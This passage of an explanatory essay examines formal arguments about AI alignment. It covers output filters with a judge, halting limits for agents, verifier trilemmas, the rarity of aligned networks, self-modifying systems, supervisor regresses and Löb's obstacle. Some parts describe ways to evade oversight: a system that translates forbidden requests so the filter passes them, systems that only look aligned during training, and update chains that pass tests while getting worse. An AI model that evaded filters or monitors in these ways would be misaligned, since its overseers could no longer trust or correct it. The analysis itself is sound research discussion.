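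Melo and colleagues give the example of a model that looks at a picture and outputs its confidence that the picture shows a cat. Its training examples carry only the labels 0 and 1, but the model can output any number, and its users want a probability. Let J approve any output from 0 to 1, and let the default be 0.5. With some illustrative figures, the filter works like this:

1. A photograph of a cat goes in, and the model outputs 1.3.
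2. J returns 0, because 1.3 is not a probability.
3. The filter outputs 0.5 instead.
4. A photograph of a dog goes in, and the model outputs 0.97.
5. J returns 1, and the filter passes on 0.97.

Every output of this system is certain to be a probability, whatever picture it is shown. But the filter replaced a confident, correct answer with "don't know" and let a confident, wrong one through. The first fault is easy to reduce with a function the article suggests, which raises values below 0 to 0 and lowers values above 1 to 1, so 1.3 would become 1. To correct the second fault, J would have to tell cats from dogs, which would make it a cat classifier itself.

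The proof that everything the system outputs has passed J holds even if J judges badly. It also holds if J is a trained classifier, as long as the classifier always gives the same verdict on the same output and approves the default. Melo and colleagues nonetheless distinguish their filter from Constitutional Classifiers, trained models that detect and block harmful content, by saying that learned alignment has no provable guarantee.

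They also point out that the same method can make a system that is provably misaligned, by replacing good outputs with bad ones. A more useful misaligned system would translate a forbidden request into one that the model accepts, then translate the answer back. The filter cannot prevent this, because the translation happens outside it.

### Closing the loop

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and nothing guarantees that it will produce the token that ends its answer, so developers cut it off after a fixed number of tokens. An agent adds a second loop, in which a program passes the model's output to tools such as a code interpreter, adds the results to the model's input and runs the model again. Some reasoning methods add another loop, in which software appends the word "Wait" when the model is about to end its reasoning, so that it continues.

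Melo and colleagues show that the agent's loop removes the guarantee in two ways. The agent may never stop, in which case J has no final output to evaluate. J also applies only to a single output of the model, not to everything the agent does.

The loop can also change what the system can compute. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, showed that a language model with limited input length is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. When he connected one of Google's models, unmodified, to an external memory, the combination could simulate a universal Turing machine. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, find that the software around a model largely determines the system's computing power. If the software replaces old text with a short summary whenever the model's input is full, the system has only a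 fixed amount of working memory, but if the software can run Python programs, the system is Turing-complete whatever the model.

That much power brings back the halting problem. Franco and Gershenson rebuild HaltHarm with an agent that uses a computer as its tool. The agent asks the computer to run one program and, if that program ever finishes, asks it to run a dangerous one.

A step limit restores the halting guarantee. Melo and colleagues suggest enforcing it with either a counter in the program that runs the agent or a parameter θ inside the model that forces its output to a final value after a certain number of steps. The agent may have several final states, provided it cannot leave them. The article suggests about 2⁵, or 32, so that specialists could examine each one. The limit should be practical, and the article gives 2^80 steps as an example of a tractable time frame, in contrast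 to 2^1,000,000, the number of states of a machine with a million bits of memory.

The counter has to cover the tools as well as the model. If it only counts rounds of the loop, a single call to a program that never finishes will hang the agent in the middle of a round. Franco and Gershenson prove that safety is decidable if there are limits on the tools' running time, the size of the values they return and the length of the agent's context, as long as a program can recognise a dangerous request. Lifting any one of those limits makes safety undecidable again. Even with all three, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and no limit on time. This is a worst-case result about predicting what an agent will do. A filter that judges each action just before the agent takes it doesn't need to predict the whole run.

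The article also proposes a time penalty, U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t), where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a cost that rises with running time t. After some time T, the cost must exceed every possible reward. If the largest reward is 100 and the cost is e^(0.1t), with t in minutes, this happens after about 46 minutes. A counter outside the model stops it whatever it is pursuing, but the penalty gives a system a reason to stop only if the system maximises U. Whether an AI pursues its stated objective is the inner alignment problem that the article set out to solve.

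To explain why halting matters, Melo and colleagues retell the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water, doesn't know how to stop it and causes a flood. A counter that stopped the broom after a thousand buckets would guarantee halting, but the room might flood after a hundred. They say that halting makes alignment decidable without making a system aligned, and that decidability "is not a solution for the alignment problem". *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* adds that a check on one halting system does not extend to any successors it builds.

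### Outputs and consequences

J evaluates outputs, but people mostly care about what happens afterwards. If J approves any payment under £100, an agent could empty an account with fifty payments of £99, and J would approve each one. Including the agent's history in the input, which Melo and colleagues' definition allows, would let J reject the payment that takes the total over a limit.

This relies more heavily on the assumption that every input has an acceptable output. A chatbot can nearly always reply, "I can't help with that." But if a car is already too close to the one in front, braking, steering and doing nothing may all end in a crash, so J can't approve any of them. The filter would have had to intervene earlier, when braking still worked, which requires J to predict the consequences of each action.

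Engineers who train AI systems by trial and error already have this problem. They use a shield, a module that blocks or changes unsafe actions before they reach the environment (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026), traditional shields need a complete model of the environment to guarantee long-term safety. Later shields work without one but typically look only one or a few steps ahead. The paper's own method looks further by learning to estimate the probability that a whole sequence of actions will end safely, and it made training considerably safer in simulated navigation tasks. But these estimates don't prove that the actions are safe, and nobody has the complete model of the world that a traditional shield would need to guarantee an AGI's long-term safety.

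Franco and Gershenson note that a chatbot can cause harm just by producing text that leads someone to commit a crime. To rule this out, J would also have to predict how readers will respond.

### Useful answers and safe defaults

A program that ignores its input and always outputs an approved default passes J every time. It is aligned by the article's definition but useless. The proof therefore establishes A(x) under that definition, but not G(x), the capability condition. If J rejects 1% of a capable model's outputs, the filtered model loses little capability, but if J rejects nearly everything, the filtered model is hardly better than the program that always gives the default. Step limits also reduce capability, and Melo and colleagues acknowledged in the 2024 version that penalising long runs would do so.

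One could make J require usefulness by having it reject refusals whenever a good answer exists. But then "I can't help with that" no longer works as the default, and the filter needs another source of good answers when the model fails to provide one. In principle, it could try every possible output in order until J approved one, and this search would answer every question without the model. In practice, the search would take far too long, and the judge would need much of the intelligence the model was supposed to supply. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that filters separate from the model face severe computational barriers.

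The filter answers one version of the unknowability claim. Given a capable model that always halts and a judge that accepts refusals but seldom requires them, the filtered system is capable and provably passes the judge, and its developers know this before they run it. Neither Turing's theorem nor Rice's rules this out. The proof's value depends on the judge, J, which the article takes as given. Whether anyone can write a judge that captures human values is a separate question.

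## Limits on certifying and finding aligned systems

For a network with fixed-length inputs, a correct test for alignment exists in principle, but it may take too long to run. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) argues that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable at once. A verifier takes an AI system and answers "aligned" or "unaligned". It is sound if it never approves a misaligned system, and complete if it never rejects an aligned one. It is tractable if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Agarwal gives each system an alignment score from 0 to 1, based only on its outputs for all possible inputs. A system is aligned if it scores at least 1 − δ, where δ is a chosen tolerance.

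A verifier can easily have any two of the properties if it doesn't need the third. A verifier that approves everything is complete and fast, and one that rejects everything is sound and fast. An exhaustive check of a finite system is sound and complete, but slow. Agarwal calls the impossibility of having all three a trilemma, and *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* restates it for finite systems.

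### Hard networks and easy ones

Agarwal has two arguments for the trilemma, one about computing time and one about evidence. The first concerns networks of ReLU units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Checking a network means determining whether any input in a chosen range leads to an output in a chosen forbidden set. This problem is NP-complete, which means a fast method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that seem to have none. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, an assumption written as P ≠ NP.

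Guy Katz and colleagues published a proof in 2017. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found flaws in it and repaired them. The repaired proof turns logic puzzles into networks:

1. A puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". The question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause.
2. Build a network with one input per variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Small groups of units compute "not" and "or", and the network's output is the number of clauses satisfied.
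3. An input could also be a number such as 0.3, which stands for neither. For each input x, extra units therefore compute z = max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½, which is 0 only if x is 0 or 1. The corresponding step in the original proof let other values through.
4. If the puzzle has three clauses, forbid the output 3 when every z is 0. The network can break this rule exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

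A fast checker that was right about every network would therefore solve all these puzzles quickly. Sälzer and Lange also show that the problem remains hard even for networks with one layer and one output.

The difficulty comes from units switching on and off. If we know which units are on, the network is linear, and computers solve linear problems quickly. But k units have up to 2^k on/off patterns, too many to try one by one in a large network. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that a network with no switching reduces to a single linear problem.

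A large network need not be a hard case, though. The function that kept the cat classifier's outputs between 0 and 1 would do the same as the final layer of a network with billions of weights, and anyone could prove that bound by reading that layer alone. NP-hardness, like undecidability, is a property of a whole class of cases, and a builder can avoid the networks that encode difficult puzzles. The theorem leaves open whether a capable, aligned system could be an easy case.

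For systems that can carry out any computation, Agarwal uses Rice's theorem instead. But Agarwal acknowledges that language models with a fixed input length and finite precision are not strictly such systems, so for them the argument rests on NP-hardness.

### Nine queries and one parameter

The argument about evidence is that a fast verifier only has time to try a limited number of inputs, and a misaligned system might behave perfectly on all of them. Agarwal illustrates this with a family of systems, each with a single parameter θ between 0 and 1. A system takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than θ, and 0 otherwise. Its alignment score is 1 − θ, the share of inputs for which it outputs 1, and it counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. The system with θ = 0.04 is therefore aligned and the one with θ = 0.06 is not, but they differ only on inputs above 0.04 and up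 to 0.06, so a verifier that tries no input in that range can't tell them apart.

Agarwal derives a minimum number of mistakes from this:

1. A verifier tries n inputs, which divide the range from 0 to 1 into n + 1 intervals. The widest interval has a width of at least 1/(n + 1).
2. Place the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems in the middle of that interval.
3. All the systems with θ inside the interval respond identically to the n queries, although some are aligned and some are not.
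4. A sound verifier must reject them all. The aligned ones take up half the interval, so it wrongly rejects a stretch of aligned systems at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide.

For n = 9, the stretch is 1/20, or 0.05. If the queries are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, the first interval runs from 0 to 0.1, and the boundary of 0.05 is its midpoint. The verifier then rejects every aligned system in the family.

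The problem is in step 2, which places the boundary after the verifier has chosen its queries. A verifier that is given the boundary, 0.05, can query x = 0.05. If the output is 1, θ is below 0.05 and the system is aligned. A verifier that makes this one query is sound, and its only error is to reject the system with θ exactly equal to 0.05.

Even a verifier that doesn't know the boundary can do far better than the bound by choosing each query based on the previous answers. It tries 0.5, then 0.25 or 0.75, and so on, halving the range each time. Nine queries locate θ to within 1/512, and the stretch of wrongly rejected systems shrinks from 0.05 to about 0.001. Agarwal states the bound for any deterministic verifier, but the derivation only works if the verifier fixes all its queries in advance.

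An even simpler verifier reads θ and compares it with 0.05. It is sound, complete and fast, so the trilemma is false for the family meant to illustrate it. Agarwal's definitions allow this verifier because the system itself is part of its input. The restriction to queries appears only in the proof.

The restriction also undermines Agarwal's claim that the two arguments are independent and that the argument about evidence would therefore stand even if P = NP. If P = NP, a fast program could read the weights of any ReLU network and correctly decide whether any of the infinitely many inputs in a given range leads to a forbidden output. If P ≠ NP, the trilemma does follow for ReLU networks from NP-hardness alone, but it is then a worst-case result about all networks and does not separately limit what people can learn about a particular one.

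Agarwal's own experiment used a verifier that reads the weights. The network had two inputs and 32 ReLU units, and it had to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. The verifier used interval arithmetic, which passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. For example, if x is between 0.5 and 1, then 2x − 1 is between 0 and 1. One pass therefore covers infinitely many inputs without querying the network.

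The verifier certified areas of up to 49% of the required region and gave no verdict on areas of 64% or more. For the whole region, it could only guarantee an output of at least 0.0002. Agarwal presents this as the gap the theorem implies, but a more ordinary explanation is that interval arithmetic treats quantities that depend on the same input as if they were independent. For x between 0.5 and 1, it places x − x between −0.5 and 0.5, although the answer is always 0. A slower method could settle the question for this network, because 32 units divide a square into at most 529 regions and the network is linear in each. The network may also break the rule somewhere, since its accuracy was only 95%, in which case the verifier was right not to certify it.

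### A verifier for one system

A sound, fast verifier that approves one capable system would be enough for a builder, even if it were incomplete, and Agarwal grants that soundness and speed are compatible over a limited range of inputs. If some capable system c is aligned, a trivial verifier that approves c and rejects everything else is sound and takes almost no time. But nobody could know it was sound without already knowing that c was aligned, so the builder still needs grounds for trusting c. The trilemma is about a verifier's mistakes over all systems and doesn't address how to find those grounds.

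A crude checker can also be good enough if the network is designed to suit it. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2019) proves that for any continuous function on a bounded range, some ReLU network approximates the function as closely as one likes and lets interval arithmetic confirm nearly exact bounds. However, *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) gives a dataset of three points for which completely robust networks exist, but interval arithmetic cannot prove any ReLU network completely robust. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) shows that there is no efficient general way to construct the networks that interval arithmetic can check. A builder who needs only one such network doesn't need a general method, but the existence proof offers little help in finding a useful network.

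The objection that a verifier can read the parameters is decisive when there is one parameter. A verifier could also read billions, but it is much less clear what it could conclude from them. *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), shows that interpretation is already difficult at a few hundred parameters. Each network that ARC describes in detail has to find the second-largest number in a list. ARC's researchers studied the weights of a 10-parameter network that handles lists of two numbers, and worked out why it errs and how often (about once in 13,000 tries). They more or less understand a network with 32 parameters. They have only partly explained one with 432, which handles lists of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. They cannot yet estimate its accuracy from its weights as efficiently as by testing it on random lists. Hilton still called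 such models "remarkably challenging to fully interpret" in an August 2026 talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*.

Interval arithmetic, however, can prove properties of a network that nobody understands. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition for verifiers in which the largest network was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The rules it had to satisfy were narrow, such as keeping the same label when a few pixels change. One set of tests used vision transformers, which are closer in design to language models, but its designers kept them below 80,000 parameters because transformers are hard to verify.

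Understanding how a network works helps to keep proofs about it short. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers trained to find the largest of several numbers. They tried 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs seemed to require more insight into the network. The main obstacle to going further was that small errors built up, with no pattern that a proof could exploit.

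Verifiers do not yet scale to a whole language model, according to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026). Researchers often interpret a language model through a simpler stand-in network whose features have readable labels, such as "workplace culture". Ladner and Althoff replaced a single word in the input with a synonym and compared the 20 most active features before and after. In the worst layer of one stand-in for GPT-2, an early language model, the overlap was 0.27, where 1 would mean no change. An auditor who relied on these labels could therefore approve a request in one wording and block it in another. Unlike a verifier of arbitrary systems, a builder can make a system easier to verify. In a small example of this, Ladner and Althoff retrained a stand-in and cut the proven limit on its mismatch with GPT-2 by about 90%.

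So the objection to Agarwal holds logically for large networks, but it doesn't yet provide a practical method. It also doesn't help outsiders who can only send a system inputs and see its outputs. If they know nothing about how the system works, they can't rule out that some untried phrase makes it misbehave.

### Are aligned systems too rare to find?

According to other arguments, aligned systems may exist, but nobody could find one. The broadest of these arguments combines five barriers: aligned systems are vanishingly rare, checking one takes too long, training data lacks examples of rare disasters, the rules of safe conduct don't fit into a network, and training for capability works against safety. If aligned systems were that rare, nobody could train one, however well they could check systems for alignment.

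The argument from rarity is about the space of all possible parameter settings. With two parameters this space is a plane, and with a billion it has a billion dimensions. Mathematicians use "measure" as the general word for length, area and volume. A line on a plane has zero area, so a dart thrown at random has no chance of hitting it. According to the argument, if the aligned networks have measure zero, training will almost certainly miss them.

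Whether aligned systems have measure zero depends on the tolerance for error. In Agarwal's one-parameter family, only θ = 0 is perfect, and a single point has measure zero. With a tolerance of 5%, the aligned systems make up 5% of the family. More generally, suppose that small changes to a network's parameters change its error rate only slightly. If the tolerance is 1% and some network errs 0.5% of the time, then all networks with parameters close enough to its own also err less than 1% of the time, and they fill a positive volume of parameter space.

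The attempted proof that "robustly safe" networks have measure zero fails because it shows only that a small change to the parameters can reduce a network's safety margin. A network counts as robustly safe if its margin is at least ε, and a reduced margin may still meet that threshold. If the margin is 0.2 and ε is 0.1, the network stays robustly safe under every change that reduces the margin by less than 0.1. A further lemma is supposed to extend the result from perfect alignment to every tolerance. It can't be right, because every network qualifies at a tolerance of 100%, and the set of all networks doesn't have measure zero.

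Measure zero would not prevent anyone from constructing an aligned system either. ARC's 10-parameter network, for example, makes no errors only if certain combinations of its weights are exactly equal, so the perfect networks have measure zero. Training came close, with one error in 13,000. ARC's researchers then wrote down a perfect network by hand, using only the weights +1 and −1.

Training can find networks that random sampling would almost never produce, because it adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce a measured error. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated the chance that random parameters would behave almost exactly like Pythia 31M, a small trained language model. The chance was one in a number with about 360 million zeros.

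This also answers a geometric version of the argument, in which training follows a curve through parameter space and a typical curve misses any sufficiently thin set. A method that halves its distance from a single perfect point at every step never reaches that point, but it covers more than 99.9% of the distance in ten steps.

Another variant of the argument counts functions, but a function can be easy to write even if it is a tiny share of all possible functions. There are 2^(2^m) ways to assign yes or no to every string of m bits, so if only one of them is safe, the safe share for m = 10 is about one in 10^308. The function that tests whether one five-bit number is larger than another is equally rare, and any programmer can write it in one line.

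A more serious version of the argument from rarity compares aligned systems with those that only look aligned in training. Scherlis and Belrose's results fit the hypothesis that training favours simple behaviours because they take up more of the parameter space. Training will tend to produce systems that only look aligned if they take up more of that space than aligned systems with equally good training results. That would be a strong reason to distrust today's methods, but nobody has measured the relative volumes, and a different network design or training objective could change them.

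### The remaining barriers

Großmann cites another hardness result, the barrier of checking, as showing that in some settings, checking an expressive system against a stringent safety requirement is coNP-complete, which makes it about as hard as the ReLU problem. The proof turns a formula with m yes-or-no variables into a system that misbehaves wherever the formula is false. If such a system fails at all, it fails on at least a fraction 2^−m of inputs, so the proof still works when the tolerated error rate is below 2^−m.

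Under the restriction on tolerance, the proof applies to a tolerance of one in a billion only when m is at most 29. Such a system has at most 537 million inputs, and a computer can check them all directly. For larger systems, testers can use random inputs instead. Three billion random tests without a failure would give them about 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion. This covers only inputs drawn in the same way as the tests, so it offers no protection against an adversary who searches for inputs that cause failures.

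The missing-data barrier rests on the correct calculation that a system needs about a million examples from random experience to see a one-in-a-million disaster. But AI developers can write or simulate the cases they need, just as pilots practise engine failures in simulators. Developers may fail to imagine some kinds of disaster, which is a reason for caution but doesn't prove that alignment is impossible. The storage barrier depends on the assumption that an AI must memorise every law and custom, but an AI could look up a law, ask someone or decline to act, as people do.

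The claim that training for capability works against safety is a claim about gradients, the directions in parameter space that improve each goal fastest. Even if the two gradients conflict, some direction improves both goals unless the gradients are exactly opposite. Suppose the gradient for capability is (1, 0) and the one for safety is (−0.6, 0.8). A small step along the capability gradient makes the system less safe, but a small step along their sum, (0.4, 0.8), improves both goals equally. Finding such a direction requires a measure of safety, which brings back the problem of defining alignment.

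A related theorem is meant to show that no alignment technique works on every system. Given any list of techniques, the proof constructs a system that supposedly none of them can align. On inputs labelled k, this system does the opposite of what technique k would make a safe system do. But technique k can replace the system with one that lacks this bad behaviour. A technique that replaces every system with the same harmless program aligns them all, so the theorem is false as stated. Even if the result also had to be capable, a technique could always return the same capable and aligned system, if one exists. A correct theorem of this kind would still not rule out a technique that works on the one system its builders choose.

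### Which claims the results support

Assuming P ≠ NP, Agarwal's hardness result supports the claim that no general test for alignment can work within a time limit. The argument about evidence supports the claim that alignment is unknowable only for people who can do nothing but query a system. Builders can also read their own system and design it to be easier to check, so the argument doesn't support the claim in general.

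The five-barriers argument is mainly an argument that people cannot build an aligned system. Its result on checking supports the claim that there is no general test for alignment in the worst case. The rest gives reasons to expect that finding an aligned system will be difficult, but does not show that people cannot make one. Neither line of argument supports the claim that no aligned system can exist. Agarwal's example includes aligned systems, though not capable ones, and a set of measure zero need not be empty.

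## Systems that rewrite themselves

A proof that a design is safe applies to the program as it stands. If the program can rewrite its own code or design its successor, the proof may not cover the new version. In the second part of *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Jose Pascual Gumbau Mezquita argues that no algorithm can solve this problem. He concludes that an AI cannot both be general and have a lasting certificate of safety.

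### Safe now, safe after the next change

Gumbau Mezquita models self-modification as an operator Φ, a computable function that takes a program's number x and returns the number of the program that replaces it. Applying Φ repeatedly to a starting program x₀ produces the sequence x₁ = Φ(x₀), x₂ = Φ(x₁), and so on. What Φ does to a program may depend only on what the program computes, not on how its code is written.

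His main theorem is about operators he calls disruptive. An operator is disruptive if at least one safe program has an unsafe successor, and if the silent program, which never outputs anything, counts as unsafe and has an unsafe successor. For such an operator, no algorithm can decide for every x whether x and Φ(x) have the same status, both safe or both unsafe. The proof uses Rice's theorem. Having the same status as its successor is a property of what a program computes. The silent program has this property and the safe program with an unsafe successor lacks it, so Rice's theorem applies.

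Gumbau Mezquita infers that even someone who knows that x is safe has no algorithm to tell whether Φ(x) is safe, but his own example shows that this doesn't follow. In it, a program is safe if it gives an answer for every input, and Φ keeps the program's answer to the input 0 and deletes all the others. Φ(x) is therefore unsafe for every x, so an algorithm that always outputs "unsafe" is correct. No algorithm can decide whether x itself is safe, but he assumes that this is already known.

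Other operators do behave as he claims. Suppose each new version runs the previous version on input 1 and harms people if that run finishes. Some harmless programs finish on input 1 and others run forever, so an algorithm that could tell which harmless programs have harmful successors would solve the halting problem. The corrected result is that *some* operators make safety unpredictable from one version to the next, but a designer has one starting program and can choose the operator.

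### Choosing the operator

Self-modification alone does not rule out proof. The program from the forum thread alters its code and then restores it, repeating this forever, and anyone can prove what it does by reading its two versions. Gumbau Mezquita could reply that the program has stopped changing in the sense that matters, because it always computes the same thing. He calls such a system static, and he claims that only a system that eventually becomes static can have a lasting certificate and that a static system is narrow, not general.

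A system that rewrites itself can still be proved harmless. For example, suppose version n of a program prints the first n prime numbers and then replaces itself with version n + 1. No two versions compute the same thing, but one short proof shows that they are all harmless.

The approach used for printing primes, a very narrow task, also works for a program that can compute anything. In the example of the interpreter that skips every instruction to open a safe, the system can rewrite the program inside the interpreter in any way and any number of times, but it cannot change the interpreter itself. The system can therefore adopt any new method of computation and keep changing indefinitely, and it provably never opens the safe.

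Gumbau Mezquita accepts the principle. He writes that if a designer limits Φ to certain permitted changes, his theorem may no longer apply, though the system would lose some capacity for self-improvement. The choice he offers between certification and generality therefore depends on his requirement that a general system be able to modify itself without restriction. An AGI in the ordinary sense only has to match people's intellectual abilities, and none of these obviously requires the power to remove one particular safeguard.

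A more flexible rule is to accept a new version only if it comes with a proof that it is safe, and to leave the proof checker unchanged. If the proofs are sound, no safe version can have an unsafe successor, so the operator is not disruptive. If the first version is safe, all the later ones are too. Gumbau Mezquita objects that a chain of certificates, one for each version, never amounts to a certificate for the whole sequence. That is true if the system changes regardless and somebody tries to certify the result afterwards, but under this rule a version without a proof never runs. The system does have to wait for each check to finish. Otherwise, as he points out, it would act for some time under an uncertified version.

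In about 2006, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that engineers who prove a computer chip correct have to combine human insight with algorithms, because neither is enough alone. He suggested that an AI might combine both abilities when it changed its own code, and so keep its goals stable through a great many changes. Readers on a forum disagreed about whether his approach meant proving a program correct or, less strictly, understanding how everything works before building it.

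A common objection to such schemes is that some safe changes have no proof. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove a sharper version, with the main theorems checked by computer. They call the program that accepts or rejects each update a gate, and show that no gate accepts all real improvements and nothing else:

1. Let the present program p output 0, and let any program that outputs 1 count as an improvement.
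2. Write a candidate q that contains a copy of the gate and runs it on the proposal to replace p with q.
3. If the gate accepts, q outputs 0. If the gate rejects, q outputs 1.
4. An acceptance is therefore always a mistake, because q is no better than p, and a rejection is also a mistake, because q is better.

Randomizing the gate doesn't help, even if it may be wrong up to a third of the time. It also doesn't help to ask only for a search procedure that finds one improvement whenever a list of proposals contains any. But one of the two mistakes in step 4 is less serious than the other. A gate that accepts only proposals with a proof will reject q and miss an improvement, which slows progress somewhat but doesn't make the system less safe.

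If a gate that relies on tests limits the running time of each test and the number of proposals, it can simulate everything and reliably find updates that raise the test score. But Moser and colleagues also construct a chain of updates in which every step raises the test score and lowers the true one. In a similar example by Gumbau Mezquita, version t behaves correctly on tests 0 to t and badly on everything beyond them, so testers who add one test per round never see a failure. Both sequences are artificial, and neither paper predicts that a real system would follow one, but they show that a long record of passed tests doesn't give the kind of guarantee that a chain of proofs would.

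### Trakhtenbrot's theorem and finite machines

Gumbau Mezquita uses another theorem against Melo and colleagues, who keep their AI finite and make it halt so that people can check it. He concedes that an exhaustive search can verify one fixed, finite system at one moment. But he objects that a self-modifying AI might become any of infinitely many finite systems, and that a useful guarantee would have to cover them all.

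In 1950 the mathematician Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can list all the statements that are true in every finite structure. A structure here is a collection of objects with some relations between them, and the statements are those of first-order logic, which are built from "for every object", "there is an object" and the usual connectives. The proof turns the halting problem into a question about grids:

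1. For any Turing machine M, write a statement describing a complete run of M that ends in a halt. The objects are moments of time and cells of the machine's tape, laid out as a grid.
2. If M halts, some finite grid fits the description. If M runs forever, none does.
3. So "this description is false" is true in every finite structure exactly when M never halts.
4. An algorithm that listed all such truths would eventually confirm every machine that runs forever. Simply running a machine confirms that it halts, if it does. Together, the two methods would solve the halting problem.

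The theorem is about the set of all such statements, but a designer needs only one of them to be true. A single statement about every finite structure can be easy to prove. For example, every nonempty finite queue has a last person. Similarly, the interpreter that skips instructions to open the safe will skip them however much memory the machine has.

A designer also doesn't have to certify every finite system in advance. Each new version of a finite, halting AI is another fixed, finite system, which Gumbau Mezquita concedes can be verified, so the designer can check it before it runs. That check may take far too long, but self-modification worsens this problem only because the check must be repeated.

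### Supervising the supervisor

If no simple program can check an AGI, another AGI might be able to, with a third to check the second. This is a version of scalable oversight, which tries to help people supervise systems more capable than themselves by using other AIs. Gumbau Mezquita argues that the regress never ends, because the last supervisor is always unchecked. A supervisor weaker than the AGI will miss some violations, and one strong enough to catch them all must be an AGI too, so nobody can certify that it will still supervise correctly after it modifies itself.

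Gumbau Mezquita's argument depends on how he models a weak supervisor. The supervisor observes the AI's behavior only on a fixed, limited set of inputs, so it misses changes that affect behavior only on other inputs. A proof checker instead examines the code and the proof. Finding a proof may take great ingenuity, but checking one means confirming that each step follows a rule, and a checker of a few hundred lines can verify a proof about a program with millions of lines. Gumbau Mezquita himself lists a scheme of this kind, proof-carrying code, and agrees that its verifier stays fast.

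He also assumes that every supervisor rewrites itself, but a proof checker doesn't need to. The tower of supervisors can therefore end with a fixed program that is short enough for people to read and verify. His argument is much more persuasive when one trained AI oversees another and nobody understands either, because adding a third AI of the same kind wouldn't give anyone a reason to trust the one at the top.

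### A safe program that its own theory cannot certify

A fixed checker limits how much a system can change. An AI that improved itself thoroughly might also need to replace the part that reasons about safety, for instance with a faster one. It would then have to use proofs to decide whether to hand control to a successor that will itself act on proofs. Logic does create an obstacle here, even for a single, well-chosen design.

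A simpler program shows where the difficulty comes from. Let T be a theory, a set of axioms and rules from which a computer can derive theorems one after another. A standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual axioms for the whole numbers. The program goes through all the proofs in T and harms people if it finds a proof of a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. If T is consistent, the program searches forever and harms nobody.

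T cannot prove that this program is safe. T can prove that the program's safety is equivalent to T's consistency, so if T could prove that the program is safe, T could also prove its own consistency. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, no consistent theory that includes enough arithmetic can do this.

People who believe that T is consistent can add "T is consistent" to the axioms, and the larger theory then proves that the program is safe. But the larger theory can't prove its own consistency either, so it can't prove the safety of a new program that searches the larger theory for contradictions.

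Nobody needs to build a program like this, so designers can avoid it. A successor that acts on proofs in T is harder to avoid, because its safety also depends on whether T is reliable.

### Löb's theorem and the successor

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a more general result. The notation □φ means "T proves φ". People who trust T believe that whatever it proves is true, so they accept □φ → φ for every statement φ. According to Löb's theorem, if T proves □φ → φ, then T also proves φ. T can therefore prove this implication only for statements that it can prove outright.

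As *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, points out, Gödel's theorem is the special case in which φ is a contradiction. Löb's theorem also follows from Gödel's in a few steps:

1. Suppose that T proves □φ → φ but does not prove φ.
2. Add "not φ" to T as an axiom and call the result T′. Since T doesn't prove φ, T′ is consistent.
3. T′ proves both "not φ" and □φ → φ, so it proves "not □φ", which means that T does not prove φ.
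4. T does not prove φ exactly when T′ is consistent, because a contradiction in T′ would amount to a proof of φ in T. So T′ proves its own consistency.
5. This contradicts Gödel's theorem, so the supposition in step 1 is false.

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) applied this to AIs that design their successors. The name comes from tiles that repeat across a floor. An agent tiles if it approves the construction of agents very like itself, with similar goals, which approve others in turn. The most straightforward way of making this precise runs into what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the Löbian obstacle:

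1. Agent A takes an action only if it has found a proof in T that the action is safe.
2. A considers building B, a more capable agent that follows the same rule and also reasons in T.
3. A cannot work out everything B will do, since an agent that could would have little use for B. It has to rely on B's rule, by which B takes an action b only if T proves that b is safe.
4. To conclude that B is safe, A needs to prove in T, for every action b that B might consider, that if T proves b is safe, then b is safe.
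5. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only for actions that it can already prove safe.
6. A therefore finds no general proof that B is safe, and its own rule forbids it to build B.

The failure extends to obviously terrible actions. Suppose T proves that releasing a certain virus is unsafe. To be sure that B won't release it, A would have to prove that B will never find a proof in T that releasing it is safe. B's proof would make T inconsistent, so to rule it out, A would have to prove that T is consistent, which A can't do in T.

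This obstacle differs from the objection that some unusual safe programs have no proof, because it blocks an ordinary change, the replacement of an agent by a better one that works on the same principles. But it limits only what A can prove in T. If everything T proves is true, B is as safe as A, and people who trust T can prove this in a stronger theory before they switch A on. The obstacle therefore does not establish the unknowability claim. It threatens the plan to certify only the first AI and rely on its own proofs to carry the guarantee through any number of rewrites.

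### Ways around the obstacle

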